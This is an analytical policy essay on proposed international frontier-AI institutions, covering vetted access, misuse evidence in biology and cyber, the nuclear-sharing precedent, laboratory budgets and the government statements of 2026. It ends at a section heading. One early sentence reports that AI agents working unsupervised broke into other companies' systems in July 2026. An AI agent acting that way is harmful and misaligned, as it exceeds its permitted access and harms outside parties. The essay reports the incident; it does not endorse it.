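| "Trusted partners" plan | The company's vetting and filters | Washington can end an exemption; nothing restrains Washington | The company's own security | Nothing published |

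The proposals focus most on theft, probably because any project has reason to protect its property, dangerous or not. They offer much less protection against harm by a project's own members.

MAGIC has the most complete row, but its entries apply mainly to models above its compute limit. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge the risk that people misuse smaller models, but they considered those models largely controllable because humans supervised them. That was reasonable in 2023, but it is less so now that AI agents work for hours without supervision and have broken into other companies' systems, as happened in July 2026.

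Publication is also a harder problem than the table may suggest. Petropoulos and colleagues took their idea of releasing models in stages from Seger and colleagues, who recommend that developers assess how others might alter a model as well as how it behaves on release. Neither precaution covers research that improves models in general. MAGIC would check such research before releasing it, which would slow down everyone who could have used it for safety. CAIRNE's visiting scientists would take it home without such a check.

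Safeguards can also work against each other. MAGIC's scientists could go to prison for disclosing secrets, which would deter spies but also scientists who wanted to report a government's misuse of the project. Petropoulos and colleagues want public safety assessments, whistleblower protection, and disclosure of what the laboratory's models can do, including models still in training. These measures would give a thief some idea of what is worth stealing. They are probably still justified in a laboratory that several governments control, because those governments may want to hide their own misuse.

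### Restraining a member government

Vetting individuals does not restrain the state that employs them, and it may not reveal what that state intends. An engineer protecting a power grid and a military officer planning to attack one may need the same list of weaknesses, and both can truthfully say that they work for their country's security.

The laboratory proposed by the Centre for Future Generations would have the clearest penalties, up to expulsion. Petropoulos and colleagues complain that existing international institutions often lack good procedures for disciplining members. But their examples of serious breaches are passing on technology without permission and deliberately obstructing the laboratory's mission. A government that used the laboratory's models against dissidents might not commit either breach, though it might no longer meet the criteria on human rights. The other members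 would have to decide whether to punish it, through a board with no formal outside supervision. Votes would depend partly on investment, so the governments that invested the most would be the hardest to punish.

MAGIC would limit misuse by most governments by denying them access to the model. A government that received only the model's products, such as a finished medicine, could not use the model to read its citizens' messages. This protection would weaken if the consortium later built general-purpose systems and let members use them throughout their economies. Hausenloy and colleagues would deny AI chips to a member that broke the training ban, but they propose no penalty for a member that used an approved system for surveillance or war.

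Ho and colleagues suggest keeping out states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. Almost every large state uses AI in its armed forces, so applying this rule literally would exclude the Collaborative's main funders. The Collaborative would need to define forbidden uses, such as attacks on civilian infrastructure. Even then, it would assess governments only when they joined, and a country that was harmless at its admission could have a coup the following year.

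Hosted access at least allows a provider to respond to misuse. But the provider must first notice it, and few governments would let a foreign body read their most sensitive requests. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system Anthropic is preparing for business customers, might help. Anthropic says it will run automated safety checks on prompts and answers that stay in the customer's own storage. A shared institution could offer governments a similar arrangement. Because a government suspected of misuse would hold the evidence, the members would need to agree in advance on who would receive an alarm and what would happen next.

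Only Forethought's project has safeguards aimed at its most powerful member, mainly splitting the encrypted weights, and these would be much weaker once the model was running in an American data centre. Less developed plans have not addressed this question, and it is hard to design a way to discipline members before knowing who they are. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, acknowledges that his definition of a "CERN for AI" leaves open which countries would take part and how they would make decisions (Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*).

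### How large the danger is

The need for these precautions depends on how much a frontier model helps someone who wants to do harm. The most direct public evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which tested people in a real laboratory.

Researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

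Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

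So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Given the actual numbers, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

The study's other limits could lead it to overstate or understate the risk. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models are now more than a year out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

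The trial also studied novices, so it is informative about a novice who opens an account or downloads a model, but it is a poor guide to the danger from researchers admitted to a shared laboratory. Those researchers would be experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and already know how to work at a bench. Hong and colleagues themselves suggest that this difference may explain why AI has helped trained researchers in other studies.

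#### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic's tests are more relevant to experts. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. CB-1 concerns help with making existing weapons. A model would reach CB-2 if it could give a well-resourced team the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and use a new weapon.

Anthropic has treated all its recent top models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In June, it said the CB-2 judgment was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also expressed some uncertainty in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. In November, it decided that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2.

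Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise that informed the November decision. Teams used the model to work on a problem about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that somebody without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce a team's submission, up from 8.4 days for submissions made with Opus 5.5. Most participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small changes to existing work.

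A model that saves experts weeks but has poor judgment is a moderate danger, and Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the higher threshold. He is less confident that testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic depends heavily on labor-intensive tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, and Anthropic has since released new Mythos models about every ten to twelve weeks. An international laboratory would need its own expert testers to keep up, or it would have to rely on the companies' results.

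#### Cyberattacks

The danger is easier to see in cyber security, because an attacker needs no laboratory and can act on a model's answer at once. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities, up from 78.3% for the September version. The same ability makes these models valuable to defenders. It also makes a shared institution's choice of users more urgent in cyber security than the biology trial alone would suggest.

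### Vetted access in practice

Companies already give some vetted users access to capabilities that they withhold from the public, so a shared institution would not have to invent the practice. Anthropic has the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists.

Anthropic at first supplied Mythos 5 only through Project Glasswing. By November, any organisation doing beneficial work in cyber security or biomedical research could apply for access, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The virologist's university could therefore ask for the help that Fable refuses him. This is more than most of the international proposals offer, although the US government could again require a licence for every foreign user.

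Anthropic's product page describes the users as vetted organisations but does not list the grounds for rejecting one. Anthropic must also rely heavily on each organisation to oversee its own users, since a university may have hundreds of biologists and the company cannot know them all. A shared institution could copy the arrangement if it made each member organisation responsible for its own users and excluded careless organisations.

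Anthropic continues to check users after admitting them to Mythos. By default, it keeps their data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. But some approved cyber security customers already had agreements under which the company keeps no data, and they may keep these agreements until the new monitoring system is ready. This exception is understandable for firms with sensitive data, but it means that, for now, Anthropic has no stored record to examine for some users of a model with powerful hacking abilities.

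OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners in June, and by November it had a specialised model called GPT-6 Cyber. Because more than one company is building such models, an attacker rejected by one can try another. Companies, or an international body acting for them, could reduce this risk by sharing the names of users they had expelled, but a mistaken expulsion would then shut an honest researcher out everywhere.

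The known results concern benefits more than misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Glasswing's participants have used the company's models to secure critically important software. This is a good reason to continue, but it doesn't show that the vetting works, because a few users could do harm unnoticed while the programme produced the same benefits. Figures on rejected applications, closed accounts and confirmed cases of misuse would be more informative, and an institution that spent public money could be required to publish them.

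### How long restricted access matters

Vetting loses its purpose once anyone can download an equally capable model. In late 2026 the best open-weight models still trail the leading public models, by roughly three to six months based on estimates by Abecassis and colleagues.

Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. With a lag of three to six months, open-weight models of similar general ability would appear between September and December. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could help well-resourced attackers. If the lag were the same in biology, those attackers could get the same help from an open-weight model now or soon, without anyone's permission. The lag may well be longer in biology, because developers can leave dangerous material out of training and a good general model is not necessarily good at virology. Still, a treaty that took two years to negotiate could not prevent the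 spread of abilities that existed when the talks began.

A head start of a few months helps defenders more in some fields than in others. A software company that learns of a flaw can often fix it within weeks, so giving defenders a model six months before attackers have an equally capable one could prevent many break-ins. Developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer, so restricting access to a biology model for six months mostly postpones the danger, unless defenders use the time to start work that will finish later.

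Open models take time to catch up with each new frontier model, so a shared institution would always have something worth restricting. But it should also lift old restrictions. If an open model can already answer the virologist's question, refusing him no longer protects anyone and leaves him worse off than an attacker who never asked for permission. An institution could review each restriction every few months against the best open models and drop those that only hinder honest users. None of the proposals includes such a review.

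Governments could lengthen the lag by stopping companies from publishing weights, as MAGIC's ban would do for large new models, but they could not make the lag permanent. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. By then, many governments and companies outside the institution could build it without stealing or downloading weights.

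## What the sharing of nuclear technology did to weapons programmes

Nobody has tried these safeguards on a frontier model that countries share by treaty. The closest precedent is nuclear technology, which governments have shared for peaceful use since the 1950s while trying to stop the recipients from building bombs. Several AI proposals borrow from the institutions that this effort produced. Political scientists have used statistics to study whether the sharing spread weapons, and their answers depend on what was shared.

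### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, advisers to the US government published the Acheson-Lilienthal report. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) recounts that the advisers recognised that atomic weapons and civil atomic energy need the same industry and technology. They did not believe that inspection alone could keep the two apart. An inspector at a national plant would have to work out what its owners meant to do with their uranium, and the owners could change their minds after the visit.

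The advisers therefore wanted an international authority to own the dangerous stages, including uranium mines, enrichment plants (which concentrate the kind of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction) and reactors that produce plutonium in quantity. Countries could do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence. Cheating would be easier to recognise because any enrichment plant the authority did not own would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries so that no government could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

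Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no state could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

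MAGIC would also reserve the dangerous work for one international body, so the countries creating it would have to settle the same dispute about who moves first. If American companies kept their best models until the ban was working everywhere, China would have to stop training while the United States was ahead. If they gave the models up at once, the United States would lose its lead before it knew whether China was complying.

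### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA's bargain

International ownership had failed, so the United States tried sharing instead. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the UN on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957, but it became mainly an inspector and a source of technical help. It did not open its own fuel reserve until 2019. Rauf (2015) connects the idea of such a reserve with Eisenhower's speech.

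Under the bargain that developed around the agency, a state without nuclear weapons promises not to seek them and lets inspectors check its civil nuclear material, and in return it gets access to peaceful nuclear technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended this bargain to most of the world. The right to peaceful technology can include enrichment and reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from used fuel), either of which can supply material for a bomb. A state can therefore come close to having a weapon without breaking the treaty.

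The IAEA also gives practical help. In 2010 it spent $114 million on 890 projects, in fields from cancer treatment to uranium mining. By 2006 it had provided more than 12,570 person-years of training. Most of the help consists of equipment, courses and expert visits for poorer countries, so it resembles the UN's plans for AI capacity more than a frontier laboratory.

### India's test of 1974

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised both countries that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes. It maintained that the explosion was peaceful and that it had therefore kept its promise. The IAEA did not inspect CIRUS, and India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

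Supplier countries responded to India's 1974 nuclear test by tightening their export rules. The main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules, and in 1977 the IAEA decided to stop helping states with enrichment and reprocessing. From 1978 the United States exported nuclear goods only to countries that accepted inspections at all their nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt the same condition until 1992.

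An AI provider that relied on a promise of "peaceful" or "beneficial" use would be as exposed as Canada was. A government could describe hacking a foreign power station as defensive research, perhaps sincerely.

### Studies that found a danger

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Using statistical tests and case studies, he found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, was associated with a higher risk. Fuhrmann argues that civil help makes a bomb cheaper and easier to build, so a government under threat is more tempted to try. He concludes that any form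 of nuclear assistance can contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons.

Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor replied to the article in the same journal, in *Correspondence* (2010). Kroenig's research concerns a much narrower kind of help: bomb designs, large amounts of bomb material, and plants for enrichment or reprocessing. He found that countries receiving this "sensitive" help were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. If the danger comes mainly from such help, suppliers can withhold a short list of items and keep sharing most civil technology, but that will not be enough if Fuhrmann is right about training and research reactors.

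In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own aid. For each year from 1972 to 2000, they counted each country's projects related to nuclear fuel and reactors, such as finding uranium deposits, making fuel or choosing a reactor site. They then tested whether countries with more of these projects were more likely to have a weapons programme the following year, allowing for factors such as industrial strength, military disputes and rivals with nuclear weapons.

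The average country had 0.7 such projects at a time and a predicted 0.14% chance of having a weapons programme in a given year. With 4.1 projects, the predicted chance rose to 0.75%, more than five times as high but still very small. The same increase had a larger effect on a country that already worried its neighbours. With the other conditions set to match Iran's in 2000, the increase raised the predicted chance by 12 percentage points.

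The IAEA's selection of projects was also careless. According to a former inspector whom Brown and Kaplow interviewed, all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources that IAEA aid had helped to develop. Before 2005 the agency's inspection department reviewed aid projects only after they were approved. One retired official who was shown a set of projects marked several as risky and found that nobody had planned how to handle an objection. The member states that voted on projects often saw little more than a title and a budget. The panels that would judge applications to the UN's AI fund or a joint laboratory could fail in the same way if they saw only a paragraph about each project and had a mandate to spread the technology.

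### Why power stations rarely led to bombs

Miller asks, more narrowly, whether countries with nuclear power programmes are more likely to seek or get the bomb. He counts a country as having a programme if it has a power reactor operating or under construction. By 2009, 28 countries had met this definition without ever pursuing a weapon. Some, including Japan, Finland and Sweden, had dangerous neighbours.

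From 1954 to 2000, the yearly chance of starting a weapons programme was 0.17% for countries with an operating power reactor and 0.25% for those without one. If reactors under construction count too, the result reverses, with 0.51% for countries that had a power programme and 0.20% for the rest. These percentages come from very few events:

0.51% × 780 country-years ≈ 4 starts

0.20% × 5,418 country-years ≈ 11 starts

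The result can therefore depend on a single country. Iran is among the four, although work on its power reactor had stopped when it began its weapons programme. After Miller controls for wealth and industrial capacity, having a power programme is associated with 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, but this difference is not statistically significant. Industrial capacity is associated with odds about seven times as high. Miller concedes that the data have limited power to detect an effect. They are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one.

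Among countries that sought a bomb after 1954, four of the nine with a power programme succeeded (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), compared with three of the eight without one (China, Israel and North Korea). North Korea's classification is doubtful because a foreign consortium began building a power reactor there in 2002 and stopped a year later. Counting it as having a power programme would change the figures to five of the ten with a programme and two of the seven without.

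A power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but it seems to make little difference. Miller suggests that this is because it also attracts attention and creates dependence. To test whether power programmes attract attention, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking a bomb. The assessments underestimated the weapons programme 14.8% of the time if the country also had a power programme, and 51.5% of the time if it did not. But they overestimated the weapons programmes of countries with power programmes 48.1% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the others, so they were not much more accurate about countries with power programmes. Countries with a power programme were also more than three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year.

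In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands about Taiwan's nuclear work. Most said that Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat, and Canada also said it would not supply reactors if Seoul built a reprocessing plant. Both countries gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. They also relied on the United States for their defence, so fuel was only one reason.

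This pressure works only if the supplier is willing to use it. The United States put sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived them when other foreign policy aims seemed more important, and both countries now have nuclear weapons.

### Why the studies disagree

The three studies measure different things, and their results are more compatible than their titles suggest.

| Study | What counts as sharing | Period | Outcome | Result |
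|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civil cooperation agreements | 1950–2000 | Starting a weapons programme; getting the bomb | Both more likely |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA projects on fuel and reactors | 1972–2000 | Having a weapons programme | More likely |
| Miller | Power reactors, built or under construction | 1954–2000 for starts | Starting a weapons programme; getting the bomb | No clear difference |

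More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. They may have gained training and contacts without acquiring anything that a supplier could later shut down. Miller also leaves out research reactors. CIRUS, the Indian research reactor that is the best-known case of misused civil help, therefore does not count as a power programme in his study, although India does because it was also building power reactors. His finding is reassuring about power stations but provides little evidence about laboratories.

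The states that receive nuclear aid are not a random sample. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with uranium, in which case the ambition leads to the aid. Brown and Kaplow tried to separate cause from effect by looking at aid received three years earlier. This earlier aid was still associated with a higher chance of starting a weapons programme, though the evidence was weaker. It did not predict whether a state would continue one. They infer that aid may encourage some states to start a programme, while states that already have one seek out useful aid.

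Suppliers also choose whom to help, and governments often choose friends. Pakistan, North Korea, Iraq and Iran received a lot of nuclear help from the IAEA but relatively little from individual states. In Brown and Kaplow's tests, agreements between states no longer had a significant effect once IAEA aid was included. Miller considers whether suppliers made power reactors look safer than they are by keeping them from the most dangerous countries. He finds that such efforts stopped construction only in Libya, which already had a weapons programme.

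Inspections and dependence probably explain much of the remaining difference. Miller suggests that losing a power programme hurts a country far more than losing a training course or a technical agreement. A state with a large power industry remains vulnerable to a cutoff for as long as it relies on outside help, while one that has learned to process uranium keeps that knowledge after the help ends.

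Sharing nuclear technology can create risk even where no bomb follows. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries built enrichment or reprocessing plants without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of them had power programmes. Some of these countries could build a bomb fairly quickly if they decided to, a risk that counts of weapons or weapons programmes leave out.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

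The IAEA's fuel bank is an example of sharing a dangerous resource under a written access rule. The bank holds 90 tonnes of agency-owned low-enriched uranium, the main ingredient of reactor fuel, at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* reports that the stock is enough to fill the core of one large reactor or refuel it three times. Donors, including the United States, the EU, Kuwait and Norway, pledged $150 million to set up the bank and run it until 2036.

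A member state can draw on the reserve only if it meets all five conditions that the IAEA has published:

- Exceptional circumstances have interrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant.
- The state cannot get the fuel on the market, from another state or in any other way.
- The agency's latest inspection report found no diversion of declared nuclear material.
- The agency's board is not considering any problem with inspections in that state.
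- The state has an agreement that opens all its nuclear material to inspection.

The director general decides whether a request meets the conditions and keeps the board informed. The state must pay the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and it may not enrich, reprocess or pass on the material without the agency's consent. Inspections and security rules still apply after delivery.

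These rules are clearer than most in the AI proposals. They specify who decides and on what grounds, and they do not require a state to be a democracy or an American ally. India and Pakistan would fail the last condition because they accept inspections only at some of their facilities. The fourth condition is more open to abuse, since an accusation still before the board is enough to block a request. The published conditions also include no appeal process.

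Nobody has tested the rules under pressure. The plant's operator said that no state had requested fuel since the bank opened in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. A reserve of last resort should seldom be needed, and the IAEA designed this one not to distort the commercial market, so the lack of requests need not mean that the bank has failed. It may reassure a government that would otherwise want its own enrichment plant. But the bank does not require states to give up the right to build one, and a country with a dozen reactors could not rely on a reserve that holds enough fuel for only one.

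An AI reserve could copy the published conditions, the named decision-maker and the limits on use, but it would have to respond much faster. Reactors refuel only every year or two, so a country whose supplier has cut it off can wait some weeks for a shipment by train from Kazakhstan. A hospital that loses its AI model needs another one the same day.

### Uranium and model weights

The nuclear record is most useful for deciding whether to give governments hosted access to a model or its weights. A government that uses a hosted model depends on a supply that someone else can stop, as Taiwan did in 1977, while one that holds the weights is more like a government that has learned to enrich uranium. If Miller is right about dependence, hosted access should restrain governments better, provided that the supplier is willing to cut off a useful ally and the ally cannot easily find another supplier.

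The second condition is harder to meet for AI. When Miller wrote, only twelve countries made fuel for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. AI developers have no comparable group, and a government that loses access to a hosted model can download an open one. Miller worries that American influence is shrinking even in nuclear trade, as Russia and others win more of the reactor business.

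Inspection transfers less well to AI. The fuel bank's uranium is stored in 60 steel cylinders of about one and a half tonnes each, so an inspector can detect a theft by counting and weighing them. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a count would not reveal the theft. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence argued that as AI spreads, it will become less and less believable that any one state or group of states could control it.

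Inspectors can also measure how dangerous uranium is. Low-enriched uranium contains less than 20% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and a state has to enrich it further to make a practical bomb. No such measurement separates a safe AI model from a dangerous one, and someone who has the model's weights can remove its safeguards without building an industrial plant.

Building that plant takes time, which gives other governments a chance to respond. American intelligence noticed North Korea's reactor in 1982, two years after construction began and still years before the country could have a bomb. Someone who misuses an AI model to attack a computer network may need only minutes. The attacker also need not be a government. All three studies cover only states' weapons programmes, so they contain no estimate of how often a researcher or a criminal group would misuse a shared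 model.

AI chips resemble nuclear material more closely than model weights do. They are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and an inspector can count them in a data centre. But an inspector can learn a good deal about how a reactor ran by analysing its used fuel, whereas a chip looks the same whether it has trained a model to design viruses or to advise farmers.

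## Whether a shared institution could reach the frontier, and whether states would join

A joint laboratory can share frontier access only if it builds a frontier system or obtains one from someone else, and building one has become much more expensive since most of the proposals appeared.

### What €30–35 billion would buy

The European laboratory has the most detailed budget. Juijn and colleagues asked for €30–35 billion over three years, or €10–12 billion a year (roughly $12–13 billion at $1.15 to the euro).

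Anthropic spends more than that in three months. Its November 2026 securities filing, as reported by Fortune, showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so its operating costs for the quarter were about $17.6 billion. The filing also listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is more than 20 times the laboratory's three-year budget.

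These comparisons overstate the laboratory's disadvantage. Part of Anthropic's spending goes to serving paying customers, an expense a research laboratory could mostly avoid. Companies also pay such commitments over time. Spread over ten years, they would come to about $90 billion a year, or seven times the laboratory's budget.

Comparing single machines is fairer. Juijn and colleagues set aside €18 billion, about $21 billion, for chips and the connections between them. Colossus had $7 billion worth of hardware in March 2025. If the cost of the leading machine kept doubling every year, it would have reached $21 billion about 1.6 years later:

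$7 billion × 2^1.6 ≈ $21 billion

So the plan had enough money for the leading machine of autumn 2026. For a laboratory that opened in March 2028, the same calculation puts the cost of the leading machine at $7 billion × 2³ = $56 billion. The budget was reasonable in 2024, when the plan was written, but each year of delay roughly halves the computing power it can buy relative to the leading machine.

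The cost of a single training run is easier to manage. The laboratory would have 400,000 chips. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, or two and a half times as many as an H100, a run of 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) would use

400,000 × 10¹⁵ × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

That is about 350 times the compute Juijn and colleagues gave for GPT-4. The run's share of the three-year budget would be about €2.9 billion, including staff and buildings, so the laboratory could afford it. But the designers also want three to ten research programmes on the same machine, and most would have to wait while one used all of it. Companies have enough compute for trial runs, failed runs and several teams at once. The laboratory wanted 200,000 superchips. In 2024, Google had already ordered 400,000 of the same kind, along with millions of chips of its own design.

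OpenAI and Microsoft were also reportedly planning a much bigger machine for 2028 to 2030. Juijn and colleagues expected it to train models with 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP, about 30 to 300 times as much as the laboratory's 100-day run.

Money would be a problem in hiring too. The planned average of €500,000 a year per employee is generous for a public body, but Juijn and colleagues note that companies such as Google DeepMind offer top researchers millions of dollars in equity. Of the AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe, 71% still worked there and more than 13% had moved to the United States.

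### Pooling, following and buying

One reply from supporters of a joint laboratory is that countries can pool their public compute. In 2024 this would have achieved little, since EuroHPC's eight supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips between them, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of the year. The planned gigafactories make the reply much stronger because they would have at least 500,000 chips between them, although these would be spread across several sites. Juijn and colleagues would accept up to five computing centres if the researchers worked together in one place.

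Another reply is that the laboratory would aim to make AI trustworthy rather than to reach the frontier. If it found a way to do that, its work would be valuable even if its own models were mediocre. This is probably the best reason to build it, and also a reason to judge it by its research, because members who joined to get a frontier model might wait a long time for one.

The laboratory could also follow close behind the companies. If training costs keep falling as fast as Ho and colleagues expect, waiting one year cuts the cost of matching a given model to about a third (1 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.32). A model that cost a company $10 billion would then cost the laboratory about $3.2 billion. Juijn and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, was 100 to 200 times cheaper to use than the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and seemed to perform about as well. They add that OpenAI had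 to build large models before it could make such an efficient one, so the laboratory may not be able to skip that stage.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem for a strategy of following the frontier at a distance, because the best of them are only months behind it. A shared laboratory that trailed by a year would spend billions to give its members worse models than they could get for free. The strategy makes sense mainly as insurance in case the open releases stop.

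MAGIC would ban its competitors. A shared institution could instead obtain its models from companies, either by hiring them, as Forethought proposes, or by buying from them, as the Frontier AI Collaborative would. The European budget looks much larger when the institution is a customer. At $12–13 billion a year, it would equal nearly a fifth of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Few companies would ignore a buyer of that size, although none could protect it from an American export order.

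### The case for inspection first

Many people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI would rather have an inspectorate than a laboratory. They argue that the kind of "CERN for AI" governments might realistically build, a new laboratory trying to catch up, would stay two or three generations behind and do little for safety. They think a project that merged the leading companies and paused everyone else's work would do a lot for safety, but that the heads of those companies would be very unlikely to agree to it. In their view, the CERN idea takes political attention away from a treaty setting "red lines" that no developer may cross, followed by an inspection body modelled on the IAEA to check compliance.

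The argument has two premises. The first is that a catastrophe could be months or years away, too soon for a laboratory that governments have not yet founded to help. The second is that AI safety is held back mainly by a lack of enforcement and political will, which more research would not fix.

The second premise is more doubtful, because inspectors need research too. With today's evaluations, an inspector could catch some dangerous models but could not reliably establish that the others are safe. A joint laboratory could work on better tests, but so could a research institute with good access to models, and the institute would cost much less than a laboratory that trains its own.

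Advocates of red lines also argue that political agreement usually comes before the technical details and the institution. They cite the EU AI Act, which passed before anyone had defined every threshold in it, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, a general agreement that came before the specific controls of the Montreal Protocol. They also cite the nuclear example, but there the institution came first, since the IAEA opened eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

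The main argument against the inspection-first view is that states accept restraint more readily when they gain something by it, as they did under the nuclear bargain. Similarly, China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after its members had agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. Under an AI treaty that offered them nothing except inspections, most countries would be protecting other countries' lead.

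But access to a frontier model would do little to persuade the United States and China to join, since they have strong models of their own. A treaty could give each of them confidence that the other is also holding back, but only if it includes inspections to verify this.

The two approaches also overlap in practice. Inspectors have to use a model to test it, sometimes with the safeguards off, so an inspectorate with staff from many countries would give some foreign scientists access to frontier systems before the public had it, but only for testing. The Malawian virologist could not use this access for his vaccine research, but one of his colleagues might help decide whether the model was safe to release.

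### What governments agreed to in autumn 2026

Governments issued several statements on frontier AI between September and November 2026, but none promises any country access to a frontier model.

| Text or talks | Who joined | Notable absences | Shared access | Shared oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | 21 countries and the European Commission | United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan | To expertise and evaluation only | A possible international institution |
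| Paris Call, 9 November | Nine states and nine companies | United States, China, Germany, Google, Meta | None | Common evaluation methods, published results, incident reports |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, 23 November | Issued by a summit of more than 250 delegates | Unclear, since news reports of the summit list no signatories | Investment in AI capacity; delegates also proposed pools of basic compute | Guterres asked for a framework within a year |
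| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November | Nobody yet | Everyone except Britain | None | Independent checks on developers |
| US–China talks, September and November | The United States and China | All other countries | None | A dialogue and a channel for incidents |

#### The September statement

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, issued the first of these texts. The version published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has signatories from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

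The leaders want companies to test every frontier model before release and to give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification". The institution would also be able to convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Advocates of inspection want something close to this, but governments have agreed only to explore it, and the institution would have no stated power to stop anyone.

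The leaders considered countries without frontier models. They want to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and to ensure that every region has access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". Kenya, for example, could use such help to judge whether a model was safe for its hospitals, but it would still have to get the model from a company.

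#### The Paris Call

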